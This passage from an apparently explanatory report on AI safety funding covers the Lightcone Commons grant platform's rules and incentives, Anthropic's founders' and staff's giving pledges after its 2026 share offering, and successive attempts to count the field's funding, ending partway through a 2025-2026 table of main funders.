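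The platform relies on openness to discourage this. By default, all funders and evaluators can see an evaluator's order. If a funder changes a budget or an order at the end, the others can respond, and the round closes only when every funder has approved their own grants. If they keep changing their orders in response to each other, Habryka will arrange a compromise or remove someone. Mowshowitz thinks people can play honestly and do well, because anyone who games the system will be obvious. Gaming is probably obvious when an evaluator suddenly drops a project they had praised, but less so when they never mentioned the project.

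### Large and small budgets

Splitting costs in proportion to donors' budgets leaves small donors more money for projects that large donors don't want. Suppose a donor with $100,000 and a donor with $5 million both want to fund a project that needs $100,000. The small donor pays about $2,000 and has about $98,000 left. If they split the cost equally, the small donor would have only $50,000 left.

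But the rule counts only what a donor gives on the platform in that round. Based on the amounts they first planned to give, Tallinn would pay two dollars for every dollar Moskovitz paid towards a project they both liked, although Moskovitz gives far more in total. A donor can therefore pay a smaller share of jointly funded projects by making some grants elsewhere. Preventing this would be hard without asking donors to disclose all their giving, and many would refuse.

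The Survival and Flourishing Fund still offers matching pledges, so a charity could try to claim a match from Tallinn with money he had given it through Lightcone Commons, as a reader of Habryka's post pointed out. Habryka gives matching pledges no special treatment. An applicant can ask for one, and evaluators decide whether it would bring in new money.

### Quick grants and late payments

Rounds are meant to take place every three months, and Habryka hopes to make them monthly in early 2027. For projects that can't wait, a funder can give someone a budget to make grants immediately. These direct grantors resemble the Survival and Flourishing Fund's speculators, but the next round repays them with real money. Suppose a grantor gives a project $10,000:

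| The next round allocates | The project receives | The grantor gets back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $30,000 | another $20,000 | $10,000 |
| $6,000 | nothing more | $6,000 |
| $0 | nothing more | nothing |

Habryka encourages funders to increase the budgets of grantors whose choices turn out well and to repay part of the cost of near misses. A grantor who perfectly predicts the evaluators' opinions never runs out of money. Like speculators, grantors therefore have a reason to back what evaluators already like, unless funders deliberately reward them for being right about something the evaluators missed.

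Funders can withdraw at any time before they lock in their grants. After that they have two months to pay. The platform permanently bars anyone who doesn't, and tries to find replacement funders for the affected projects. The threat of a ban deters donors who have second thoughts, but it can't prevent a default by a donor who goes bankrupt, as Bankman-Fried's companies did.

### The first round

Habryka expected the first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million. At the launch in July, his tentative list of funders was:

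| Funder | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| Jaan Tallinn | $10 million, if others gave $10 million |
| Dustin Moskovitz | about $5 million |
| Two anonymous donors | at least $5 million together |
| Long-Term Future Fund | about $2 million |
| ARM Fund | about $2 million |
| Two named individuals | about $0.3 million together |

Although the platform was for many funders, the round depended heavily on Tallinn and Moskovitz. Funders other than Tallinn contributed about $14.3 million, enough to meet his condition. Without Moskovitz, they would have contributed only $9.3 million. If he had pulled out and nobody had replaced him, Tallinn's $10 million would also have been in doubt, and the round could have shrunk from $24 million to $9 million.

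By November the expected total had grown to about $45 million, nearly twice the top of Habryka's forecast. Lightcone Commons has since settled the round's grants and published a report on them. Moskovitz planned to give $10 million over the first year if the first round went well. Even added to the $29 million he gave through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, that is much less than the roughly $1 billion that Coefficient planned to spend on AI safety in 2026, mostly from Good Ventures. But these recommenders and evaluators don't work for Coefficient, so an applicant its staff turned down now has a separate chance at some of Moskovitz's money.

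The platform has also begun to host other funders' programmes. Habryka chose not to run special tracks, but individual funders can promote the subjects they care about. Lightcone Commons' *Apply via the Epistemics Fund* takes applications for a fund for epistemics (how people come to know things and reason well), sponsored by Ought, a former Future Fund grantee. It also enters each application in the ordinary round, where other funders can consider it.

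Adding funders doesn't protect grantees against a crash in AI shares, which could force Tallinn and Moskovitz to cut back in the same month. Chen asked people who know AI safety funding how likely the leading AI companies were to lose most of their value or revenue, say 80 per cent, within two years. One said that Anthropic's AI model Claude had estimated the chance at 10 per cent, and that their own guess would have been higher.

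### Paying evaluators a share

Donors on the platform pay a 5 per cent fee on top of their grants, with 2 per cent going to the evaluators who recommended the grants and 3 per cent to Lightcone. On $45 million, the fees would be $900,000 for evaluators and $1.35 million for Lightcone, although large donors pay less and some of the money carries no fee. One reader of Mowshowitz's post wondered how an organisation that seemed always close to bankruptcy could coordinate other people's giving. If later rounds are as large as the first, the fees could cover much of what Lightcone has been asking the public for.

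The fee gives evaluators a reason to want more money to direct and never to advise a donor to wait for something better, though it doesn't give them a reason to prefer one project over another of the same size. Donors decide which evaluators to trust partly by reading what they write, so an evaluator may do well by sounding confident and agreeing with rich donors. Evaluators also keep the fee if a grant fails. Donors can move their money to another evaluator in the next round, but they usually won't know by then whether the first grants did any good.

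Paying evaluators a percentage of the money they direct also favours large grants. An evaluator who directs $2 million earns $40,000. If a $2 million grant takes 60 hours to assess and a $20,000 grant takes 40, as in the earlier comparison, the evaluator would earn $667 an hour by making one large grant or $10 an hour by making a hundred small ones. Habryka thinks many of the most effective grants are small. The platform makes them easier to find, because staff rate and sort applications and evaluators get AI tools, but it pays evaluators very little to look for them. A fixed payment for each application investigated would remove the bias towards large grants, though some evaluators might then investigate more applications than necessary.

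A reader asked whether staff would rate applications only on clarity and completeness or also on their likely impact. Evaluators can ignore the ratings, but someone with hundreds of applications will probably start with the ones rated four or five stars. If staff tend to underrate unusual projects, the evaluators will all tend to miss the same ones.

### Courting the judges

Evaluators are publicly named and can direct millions of dollars, so applicants have a strong reason to befriend them. Mowshowitz worries about this more than about the money. People trust his judgement because he spends his time understanding things and writing about them. If friends and readers start to flatter him, or stop telling him when he is wrong, his judgement will get worse. He says this hasn't happened in his four rounds with the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and he is less worried than he was. But that fund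 runs one main round a year, while an evaluator on Lightcone Commons can be on duty all the time.

The same few people both judge who should get money and receive it. Habryka's first evaluators included himself, Yudkowsky and Soares of MIRI, and Caleb Parikh, who led two of the funds that were putting money into the round. Soares and Mowshowitz had both been recommenders in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round. Unlike that fund, Lightcone Commons lets evaluators recommend any organisation, even where they have a conflict of interest. Donors can see an evaluator's ranking and refuse to follow it, but they have to know about the conflict first, and someone new to the field may not know who used to share an office.

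Some evaluators also raise money for their own organisations. Mowshowitz helps raise funds for Balsa Research, a policy group that wants to repeal the Jones Act, a law restricting which ships may carry goods between US ports. *Giving Tuesday* (Mowshowitz, 2026), posted on 1 December, included both his advice on where to donate and an appeal for $650,000 for Balsa, which normally receives about $100,000 a year. He was open about this, and the appeal has nothing to do with AI. But an applicant hoping for a favourable evaluation might think a gift to Balsa would help, even if it wouldn't.

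Such overlaps are hard to avoid because the people who know most about AI safety organisations tend to work for one, and an evaluator with no friends in the field would take much longer to learn which projects are good. Requiring evaluators to declare their ties next to each recommendation would take little effort and give new donors some of the knowledge that insiders already have.

### Grants that nobody can stop

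Neither funders nor evaluators can veto a grant that someone else wants to make. Habryka wants people who strongly disagree to be able to use the same platform, and a veto would let any of them block the others' grants. He can refuse to process a grant through Lightcone's own nonprofit or company, but the donor can then pay the grantee directly.

This protects unusual projects but does little to stop harmful ones. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2021 round, recommenders prevented several grants by discussing them in mandatory meetings. On Lightcone Commons, evaluators can skip such discussions. Habryka expects donors to trust evaluators less if those evaluators skip them, but a donor who already agrees with an evaluator may not mind. The unilateralist's curse also gets worse as more evaluators and direct grantors join.

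Direct grants are the riskiest because they happen fastest. Funders can review each grant themselves, have Lightcone's staff go through a short checklist, or skip review entirely. Even the Future Fund's staff checked each regrantor's proposal for possible harm.

Young (2026), in *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?*, suspected that the field had returned to the "freewheeling regranting" of 2022. Leaving aside the fraud at FTX, he asked readers which of the Future Fund's grants had done the most harm and what Lightcone Commons could do better. He also wanted a way for people to report misconduct in the field, but didn't know how to create one without making people afraid to speak.

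Chen replied that AI safety needed something like a court, which could investigate allegations and give verdicts that funders, event organisers and admissions staff could all use. This might stop a dishonest applicant from trying one evaluator after another until one who hadn't heard the rumours said yes. It would be less useful against an honest group with a dangerous plan, such as publishing research that helps companies build more powerful systems before anyone knows how to control them. Experts disagree about whether particular projects like this do harm, so a court would have no agreed rule to apply. An evaluator who thinks such a grant would be a disaster can explain why in a comment, but the donor can ignore it.

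## Anthropic's founders and staff as donors

Coefficient is helping organisations expand quickly partly because it expects many new donors, above all from Anthropic, the maker of the AI model Claude. Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their shares. That 80 per cent was worth $112 billion when the company went public in November 2026, more than 60 times what the main funders of AI safety expected to give that year. Many of Anthropic's 5,300 employees are also becoming rich enough to make large donations.

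### What is promised and what is binding

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out the founders' pledge in a January 2026 essay on the risks of AI. He argued that people who get rich from the technology have a duty to deal with its economic effects, and warned of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society". *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) reports that when Anthropic applied to list its shares in October, it told investors that the pledges were voluntary and revocable. The timing and recipients of the donations are still uncertain.

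| Promise | Size | How binding it is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Founders give 80 per cent of their shares | $112 billion at the offering price | Not legally binding |
| Some founders and staff give at least 10 per cent of their income, through Giving What We Can's pledge | Depends on their income | Not legally binding |
| Staff give shares, and Anthropic adds more | Depends on the staff | Irrevocable once a charity or donor-advised fund has the shares |
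| Anthropic puts 5 per cent of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund | About $75 billion at the offering price | Needs shareholders' approval, and Anthropic will own the fund |

Shares given to a donor-advised fund may take years to reach a charity. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that Anthropic works with companies that run these funds, including Daffy, and matches employees' gifts of shares with its own non-voting shares.

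If an employee gives 1,000 shares at $83 each and Anthropic matches them one for one, the account receives $166,000 instead of $83,000. Unlike many matching offers, this one probably brings in new money, because the company would otherwise keep the matching shares and few of its investors would donate their value to charity. The investors bear the cost. Weinberg, in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, reports that Anthropic included a non-cash expense for charity in the figures it showed to prospective investors.

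The Public Benefit Fund may do little for AI safety. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the company will keep most of its safety research in-house and might use the fund to donate to nonprofits or to pay groups of people directly, such as workers harmed by AI. The board may add another 2 per cent of Anthropic's shares each time the company's value rises by 50 per cent above a baseline. If it did so after one such rise, the fund's stake would grow from 5 to 7 per cent of a company worth 1.5 times as much, making the fund 2.1 times as large.

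Anthropic's founders don't need to hold on to their shares to keep control, as founders of other companies sometimes do. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes one special share that carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally. A company that the founders set up holds this share, and a founder who gives away 98 per cent of their stake can still help decide how to vote it. A separate trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic, can choose most of the board.

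### What the founders' pledge is worth

In March 2026 Transformer estimated the pledge from two numbers. Forbes had put each founder's stake at about 1.8 per cent, and investors had just valued Anthropic at $380 billion:

1.8% × $380 billion × 80% × 7 founders = $38.3 billion

A private funding round in May valued Anthropic at $965 billion. Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. According to Anthropic (2026), the company and some existing shareholders sold 1.127 billion shares to the public at $83 each, for $93.5 billion, and seven technology companies, including Google and Microsoft, bought another $26 billion of shares. The $83 price valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion (Business Times, *Anthropic valued at US$1.5 trillion as IPO raises record US$81 billion*, 2026).

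Putting $1.5 trillion into the same formula gives $151 billion, which is too high. Each founder held about 240 million shares before the offering, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*. Together they held about 1.69 billion, so the pledge at the offering price was worth:

1.69 billion shares × $83 × 80% = $112 billion

The two answers differ because people count Anthropic's shares in different ways. A value of $1.5 trillion at $83 a share implies about 18 billion shares, of which each founder would own 1.3 per cent. *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) gives a value of $1.3 trillion at $97 a share, which implies about 13.4 billion shares and a stake of 1.8 per cent for each founder. The larger count probably includes shares that Anthropic has promised to employees but not yet issued.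 Multiplying the founders' own shares by the share price gives the value of their stakes without requiring a total share count.

Dina (2026), in *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each*, valued Anthropic at $1.6 trillion after its first week of trading. The shares then rose 34 per cent in a week and have traded above $100, according to Moadel (2026), in *Anthropic Just Rallied 34% in a Week*. Each $1 rise in the share price adds about $1.35 billion to the value of the founders' pledge, which would be worth about $135 billion at $100 a share.

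Charities couldn't turn the pledge into that much cash quickly. The founders have promised about 1.35 billion shares, more than Anthropic and its shareholders sold to the public in the company's stock market debut, the largest ever. Selling them over several years would move the share price less, but it would leave the charities' budgets dependent on how well Anthropic does in the meantime.

Staff have had few chances to sell their shares. In February 2026 Anthropic let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion of shares, but buyers reportedly struggled to find sellers because many staff thought the company was worth more than $380 billion. Existing shareholders sold less than $2 billion of shares in the November offering. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, when the price may fall if many of them sell at once.

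### How much might reach AI safety

The founders may give less than they promised. David Callahan, the editor of Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that very rich people often give little at first because they are busy. He expects Anthropic's founders to follow through, since there is little else to do with so much money. Émile Torres, a philosopher and critic of effective altruism, was more doubtful, because some of the movement's leading figures have already drifted from their values. The historian Benjamin Soskis told Pollard that few technology executives had given away most of their fortunes, but he thinks AI donors have more reason to hurry because they believe the technology is both extremely dangerous and extremely promising.

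Much of what Anthropic's founders and staff give may go to causes other than AI safety. Amodei linked the pledge to inequality, and at least one founder plans to donate to Trump Accounts, a US savings programme for children. But Anthropic has close ties to effective altruism. Nearly 30 employees, three of them recruiters, registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in February 2026. That was more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence laboratory combined. Even people who go to such conferences often choose to fund bed nets or animal welfare rather than AI safety.

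The next table shows how much these two uncertainties matter. The percentages are illustrative, and the last column spreads the money evenly over ten years.

| Share of the pledge the founders honour | Share of that going to AI safety | AI safety's total at the February valuation | AI safety's total at $83 a share | Per year at $83 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 50% | $19 billion | $56 billion | $5.6 billion |
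| 50% | 30% | $5.7 billion | $17 billion | $1.7 billion |
| 25% | 20% | $1.9 billion | $5.6 billion | $560 million |
| 10% | 10% | $380 million | $1.1 billion | $110 million |

If the founders give half of what they promised and 30 per cent of that goes to AI safety, they will add almost as much each year as the main funders together expected to give in 2026. If they give a tenth of what they promised and a tenth of that goes to AI safety, they will add less than a third of what Coefficient alone committed to AI safety in 2025.

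If Anthropic's share price halved, every figure at $83 would halve too.

Gifts from other staff would be additional. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May that the leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year in intended philanthropy. If 5 per cent of that went to AI safety, the field's funding would roughly double from its 2026 level.

### Giving before the money arrives

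In December 2025 Jeff Kaufman, who directs the pandemic early-warning group SecureBio Detection, argued that donors should respond to this prospect by giving sooner. If a charity will receive $1 million from other donors this year and $10 million next year, an extra $100,000 would raise its income by 10 per cent this year but only 1 per cent next year. Kaufman considered drawing on savings to give more immediately.

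The same reasoning applies to the whole field. With logarithmic returns, the rise in the main funders' giving from about $0.6 billion in 2025 to an expected $1.8 billion in 2026 means that:

value of a dollar in 2025 / value of a dollar in 2026 = $1.8 billion / $0.6 billion = 3

Ana could invest her $100,000 for a year instead. If it earned 7 per cent, she would have $107,000 to give in 2026, which would do as much good as about $36,000 given in 2025. She would have to more than triple her money in a year to do more good by waiting.

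Someone who held Anthropic shares might have managed that, since the company's valuation almost quadrupled between February and November 2026, although part of the rise was newly invested money. But an employee's colleagues own the same stock. If Anthropic's share price doubles and the field's funding doubles as a result, the employee can give twice as many dollars, but each does half as much good. A donor who waits benefits from growth in their shares only if it outpaces growth in everyone else's giving.

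Grantees' reserves weaken Kaufman's argument. A charity that saves Ana's gift and spends it in 2026 gets no more from it than if she had given it in 2026. A charity that expects a large grant next year can also spend down its savings this year. If every group evened out its spending perfectly, the field would spend $1.2 billion each year instead of $0.6 billion and then $1.8 billion, and a dollar would be worth the same in both years. Many groups can't do this, though. Lightcone had almost run out of money in December 2025, so a gift that month was worth far more to it than a promise of money later.

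Coefficient is hurrying partly because early money can also make later money more useful. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households by mobile phone, spent months working out what would stop it from growing quickly. This year it found investors for a stockpile of phones, which cost about $15 each, so that it can reach many more people if donations surge.

The largest risk is that the surge comes late or never. Tax rules give donors a reason to spread out their gifts, because Americans can normally deduct gifts of shares to public charities only up to 30 per cent of their income each year, though they can carry the rest forward for five years. A crash could also shrink the donations. Kaufman pointed out that nobody would claw back gifts from an honest company's employees, as FTX's estate did, but charities could still miss out on donations they were expecting.

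Suppose Ana is deciding in a year when the field receives $0.6 billion, and her savings earn 7 per cent:

| Funding next year | Chance | Good done by a dollar she saves, compared with a dollar she gives now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $1.8 billion | 60% | 0.36 |
| $0.6 billion | 30% | 1.07 |
| $0.3 billion | 10% | 2.14 |

On average, a dollar the donor saves does 0.75 times as much good as one she gives now, so she should give now. If the chances were 20, 60 and 20 per cent instead, the average would be 1.14 and she should wait. A donor who fears a crash therefore has a good reason to save some money, because grantees will need it most when other donors have stopped giving.

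Donors who followed Kaufman's advice in 2025 seem to have done well, but mostly because of Coefficient, which accounts for more than half of the 2026 total. Most of Anthropic's money is still to come, so donors face the same choice in December 2026. If Anthropic's founders and staff add $1.7 billion a year to the present $1.8 billion, a dollar given before they start will do about 1.9 times as much good as one given afterwards. That figure is an average for the field. Donors to a group that Anthropic's staff won't support have less reason to hurry, because the group can expect no surge in funding.

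### Staff who fund their employer's examiners

In February 2026 Anthropic revised its policy on catastrophic risks and recommended that leading AI companies pay independent bodies to review their safety claims. These bodies must have no financial interest in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, acknowledged on LessWrong that this requirement might not make them independent. He wrote that many of Anthropic's employees are "socially integrated into the AI safety community" and "could be a major source of donations" for the nonprofits that might review it.

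Suppose a group that tests AI models has a budget of $10 million, of which $3 million comes from forty Anthropic employees. If it publishes a damaging report on Anthropic, it could lose some of that money without anyone threatening it. Some of the donors may honestly think the report was unfair and give to someone else next year. The report might also lower Anthropic's share price, which would leave even the donors who admired the report with less to give. The group's director can foresee both effects while editing the report.

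Organisations have dealt with the problem in different ways, according to Transformer:

| Organisation | Work | Policy in March 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tarbell | Supports journalism on AI and publishes Transformer | Accepts no money from companies that develop the most advanced AI, and currently none from their employees |
| METR | Tests AI models for dangerous abilities | Accepts no money from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major risk decisions |
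| Epoch AI | Collects data on AI progress | Accepts money from large AI companies |

Tarbell's rule is the simplest to apply because it covers every employee. METR's written rule would let an Anthropic engineer donate if METR didn't work with that person on risk decisions. But METR told Transformer that it had been much stricter in practice and had turned down donations to protect its impartiality. Epoch has the loosest policy, which is easier to defend for data that outsiders can check than for a judgement about whether a model is safe. The Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and MIRI had no published policy on gifts from these companies' staff.

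The Astralis Foundation advises wealthy donors and pools their money before passing it on, so a group that refuses gifts from Anthropic's staff would have to ask who had paid into the pool. Donors can also give anonymously through donor-advised funds, which makes it even harder to find out where the money came from.

Refusing this money also has drawbacks, and it doesn't make a group independent of AI companies' success, because the group may then depend more on Coefficient, whose main donor bought Anthropic shares years ago. A better protection might be for donors to pay for several years of work in advance, so that they can't withdraw the money after a report they dislike. But a group that examines AI companies and hopes for another gift would still have some reason to soften its criticism. Groups could also cap the share of their income that comes from any one company's staff, as Habryka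 wants to do at Lightcone.

Leif Wenar, a philosopher at Stanford, thinks the answer has to come from outside the companies. He told Transformer that they would find it hard to resist competitive pressure unless there were ways to hold the whole industry accountable. For example, a government could fund examiners through a tax or fee on every developer, so that no examiner depended on the goodwill of the company it judged.

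### Which groups the donors may pass over

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum predicted that donors from the AI industry would be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them" and would favour charities that suit their interests. The commenter also warned that groups which accept the money could lose credibility, because critics could easily portray them as lobbyists for Anthropic's shareholders. Transformer's reporter thinks PauseAI, MIRI and Evitable, another critic of the race to build advanced AI, are unlikely to receive much. Groups that test models, do alignment research or write moderate proposals for governing AI are likely to benefit most. The reporter also expects Anthropic's staff to pass over groups that want less regulation, such as the Abundance Institute.

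There is some evidence against the prediction. *Misanthropic Altruism* (2026), a hostile Pirate Wires article about effective altruism, reports that more than 1,200 employees of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a statement in July urging the White House to slow their companies down. People who signed it might also fund a campaign with the same aim. But signing a statement is a much smaller sacrifice than donating, and a successful campaign could reduce the value of the shares an employee still owns. Someone who works on Claude every day has also presumably concluded that building it is better than not building it, and may sincerely oppose a pause.

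Good Ventures has been unwilling to fund campaigns for a pause, and if the prediction is right, new money from Anthropic won't fund them either. A donor who favours a pause and has no ties to the industry could therefore give to these campaigns with little risk of displacing anyone else. For the same reason, that donor might leave the funding of model testing to Anthropic's staff, except where a testing group needs money from someone who doesn't work for the companies it tests.

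The best argument for the donors is that they know the subject. Wenar, a critic of effective altruism, would be very enthusiastic about them using the money "to make their own industry better", since they work in it every day. Kat Rosqueta, who runs a philanthropy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, warned that people who have spent their careers in one part of the technology industry rarely understand the problems of the communities they want to help. Her warning applies more to gifts for reducing poverty than to gifts for AI safety.

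Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, drew on this kind of knowledge when he gave Timaeus early support. If a hundred of his colleagues each found a similar group to support, they would reduce the shortage of both grantmakers and money. But technical staff know most about the kind of research their own company does, and may overrate it. They have no special knowledge of how to pass a law or run a campaign.

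Anthropic's staff are also short of time. Kumar Garg, whose organisation Renaissance Philanthropy matches donors with scientific projects, told Pollard that spending philanthropic money well is hard and doesn't happen automatically. Many staff will probably let Coefficient or Longview decide where their money goes, and their own knowledge will then go unused.

### Political giving

Donor-advised funds can't support candidates, so employees have to make political donations with their own money. By March 2026, Anthropic's staff had given $401,250 to campaigns supporting four politicians who favour AI safety rules: Alex Bores of New York, Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado. One AI safety researcher reported giving $129,000, more than a year's income, to Bores, Wiener and related causes in 2025.

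In the 2026 elections, federal law let one person give a candidate for Congress at most $3,500 each for the primary and the general election. The limit was the same for a billionaire and a well-paid engineer, which makes a large group of rich employees unusually useful to a campaign. If a tenth of Anthropic's 5,300 employees gave the same candidate the maximum for both elections, the candidate would receive about $3.7 million.

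The law sets no such limit on gifts to groups that campaign independently of candidates. Leading the Future, a group that wants lighter regulation of AI, planned to spend $125 million in 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). The 20 per cent of their shares that Anthropic's founders haven't pledged was worth about $28 billion at the offering price, and half of one per cent of that would be more than Leading the Future planned to spend that year.

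Anthropic itself gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which works for stronger AI safeguards, and another $20 million in July. Bloomberg Law described the first gift as support for candidates, but Anthropic (2026) says that both gifts were only for public education and policy work, and that the group can't use them to influence any candidate's federal, state or local election.

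Both descriptions can be partly right, because the limit applies only to Anthropic's dollars and funging can happen inside a single organisation. Suppose the group had planned to spend $15 million from other donors on public education and $10 million on elections. Once Anthropic pays for the education, the group can move the $15 million to elections, unless those donors have also restricted their gifts. The limit works fully only if Anthropic's money pays for education the group would not otherwise have provided.

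Anthropic wants laws that would make AI developers test their most dangerous models, publish the results and submit to independent evaluation. Governments could also slow or block a model that poses a serious risk of catastrophe. Such laws could cost Anthropic a great deal, so the gifts are hard to dismiss as ordinary corporate lobbying. The laws would also create more work for the nonprofit evaluators that Anthropic's employees may soon fund. Anthropic also supports tighter export controls on advanced chips, which would hold back its Chinese competitors.

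## Counting the money: from the first estimates to the Trace database

How much Anthropic's founders will change AI safety funding depends partly on how much money the field already has. Nobody keeps official accounts. Donors can give without telling anyone, and many organisations work on AI safety only part of the time, so everyone who has estimated the total has had to choose what to count and guess the missing amounts.

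### Budgets, then donations

In February 2017 CEA published Seb Farquhar's *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*. He added up the budgets of organisations that explicitly worked to reduce existential risk from superintelligent machines, meaning the risk that they would destroy humanity or ruin its future. He counted money when it was spent on the work, regardless of who supplied it, so his totals include the cost of researchers employed by AI companies.

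| Year | Total spending | Part spent by companies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2014 | $1.75 million | $0 |
| 2015 | $3.28 million | $0.70 million |
| 2016 | $6.56 million | $1.60 million |
| 2017 (forecast) | $9.09 million | $2.10 million |

Barely a month into 2017, Farquhar forecast that the field would spend about $9 million that year, which he called a very loose guess. Later writers cite that figure as the field's spending in 2017. One of his charts showed $10.5 million for the year, partly because it included a guess of $1 million for a group that teaches reasoning skills. Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI, which began later in 2017, was worth $10 million a year, about as much as Farquhar had expected the whole field to spend.

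He filled the gaps with simple assumptions. He put the cost of a safety researcher at a company at $300,000 a year, including computing, and used conversations to estimate how many there were. He assumed that the winners of FLI's 2015 competition spent 37 per cent of their grants in 2016, 31 per cent in 2017 and the rest later. He also warned that spending could grow faster than research. If a researcher left a poorly funded nonprofit for OpenAI, their cost in his figures could rise about tenfold while they did much the same work.

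The next count measured donations instead of budgets. 80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021), mostly compiled in early 2020, estimated that effective altruist donors gave $40 million to work on AI in 2019, a tenth of their $416 million total. It left out anyone who didn't give explicitly as an effective altruist. Open Philanthropy's grants were large and irregular, so the estimate used its average for 2017 to 2019. If that average included the OpenAI grant, that one gift from 2017 accounts for a quarter of the 2019 figure for AI. 80,000 Hours guessed that all other donors to long-term causes and to the movement itself gave $30 million a year, and it divided that amount among causes based on its impressions.

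It also estimated the value of people's work. About 430 of the most engaged effective altruists worked on AI, and valuing each person's labour at $100,000 a year gave a total of $43 million, slightly more than the donations. The $100,000 figure was a guess that could be wrong by a factor of ten. Adding labour to donations, as 80,000 Hours did, also risks counting some work twice, because donations paid some of these people's salaries.

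Stephen McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, first published in 2023 and updated in January 2025, relied mainly on funders' grant databases. He counted research on risks from advanced AI and left out work on fairness, privacy, jobs and disinformation. For 2023 he found about $46 million from Open Philanthropy, $30 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $4.3 million from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF). The LTFF figure is based on his estimate that two thirds of the fund's grants were for AI safety.

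Two of his choices show how much the total depends on how a single donor is counted. He counted about $32 million from the FTX Future Fund but stopped at 1 August 2022, because many later grants had to be returned to FTX's estate. The estate recovered some earlier gifts too, so even the $32 million may be too high. He also left Buterin's gift to FLI out of his chart. Its nominal value was $665 million, nearly twice the $336 million he attributed to Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants since its founding. I think he was right to leave it out, because FLI had given away only a small part of the money, but anyone who does this should count FLI's grants as it makes them.

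The update probably missed many 2024 grants because they weren't yet in the database. McAleese's total for Open Philanthropy had grown by only $29 million from $307 million in 2023, but Coefficient Giving later reported committing $168 million in 2024 alone. That figure included security and field-building, which McAleese may have excluded, but they probably don't explain the whole difference.

### Recording every grant

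A yearly total is hard to check unless the grants behind it are public. Vipul Naik began collecting individual donations on a website in January 2017. Issa Rice, who helped build the site, explains in *Donations List Website tutorial and request for feedback* that it covers gifts by large foundations and by individuals who have made their giving public, many of them effective altruists and rationalists. Naik and Rice added donors as they got to them and didn't estimate missing donations, so the site's totals depend on which donors they had reached. They also updated the data irregularly and assigned causes ad hoc, so the same cause could appear under several names.

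Some questions require individual records rather than totals. Rice used these records to look for money that had passed indirectly from Open Philanthropy to MIRI, checking whether organisations that received Open Philanthropy grants, or their employees, had then donated to MIRI. One reader used the site to find out where the money for their own work originally came from.

Manifund's staff built Trace, a larger database of the same kind, because they kept needing to know how much a group had raised and from whom. According to *Announcing Trace*, it listed $2.8 billion of AI safety funding when it launched in August 2026, in more than 4,500 grants from over 700 funders. By 1 November it listed $3.5 billion, in more than 4,900 grants from over 800 funders.

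Trace combines funders' public lists, American tax filings, recipients' announcements and some of Naik's data, which he warns is preliminary. If a funder doesn't report its grants, Naik leaves the gap, but Manifund's staff enter their best guess at the funder's total and mark it as an estimate. An AI system assigns most of the cause labels, which are needed to separate AI safety grants from the many grants for animal welfare and other causes in the lists Manifund copied.

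Estimates can make up most of a funder's total in Trace. It puts the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund's giving at $47 million, but only 9 per cent of that is in itemised grants. The growth of Trace's overall total is also a poor guide to the growth of giving, because the total rises when staff find an old grant or add an estimate as well as when donors give more. Between August and November it gained $700 million from only about 400 more grants, or $1.75 million each, nearly three times the earlier average.

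### The main funders in 2025 and 2026

For recent years the most useful list is Manifund's bulletin of 1 November 2026. Several of the funders on it have received little attention so far:

- The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, pays for what it calls AI resilience. This includes the safety of AI models, defences against biological and computer attacks, and AI's effects on young people.

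- Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, works on the misuse of AI, the welfare of AI systems and cooperation between them.
- The Astralis Foundation, based in Britain and Sweden, supports AI safety in Europe and international cooperation in Asia, including with China.
- The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF), which the former BlackRock portfolio manager JueYan Zhang founded in 2023, specialises in urgent grants.
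- Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, mainly funds academics.
- The GTR AI Safety Fund is the programme of a German investor, Jan Beckers, who has committed €50 million over three to seven years.

| Funder | 2025, $ million | Expected 2026, $ million | Basis of the 2026 figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | Its own forecast |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | Estimate, from $130 million in preparation in June |
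| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | Target on a hiring page, since removed |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | Upper limit for all its causes |
| Astralis Foundation | unknown | 100 | Target in a job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | Published recommendations |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | Its own forecast |
| AISTOF | 15 | 40 | Private communication |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | Estimate |
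| BlueDot Impact | about 0 | 11 | Ten months of grants, extended to a year |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | unknown | 10 | Beckers's pledge, divided by years |
| Manifund | 6 | 8 | Ten months of donations, extended to a year |
| LTFF and its successor | 1.2 | 4 | Money left plus expected fundraising |
| Total | 566 | 1,852 | |

Coefficient's share is therefore:

2025: $409 million / $566 million = 72 per cent

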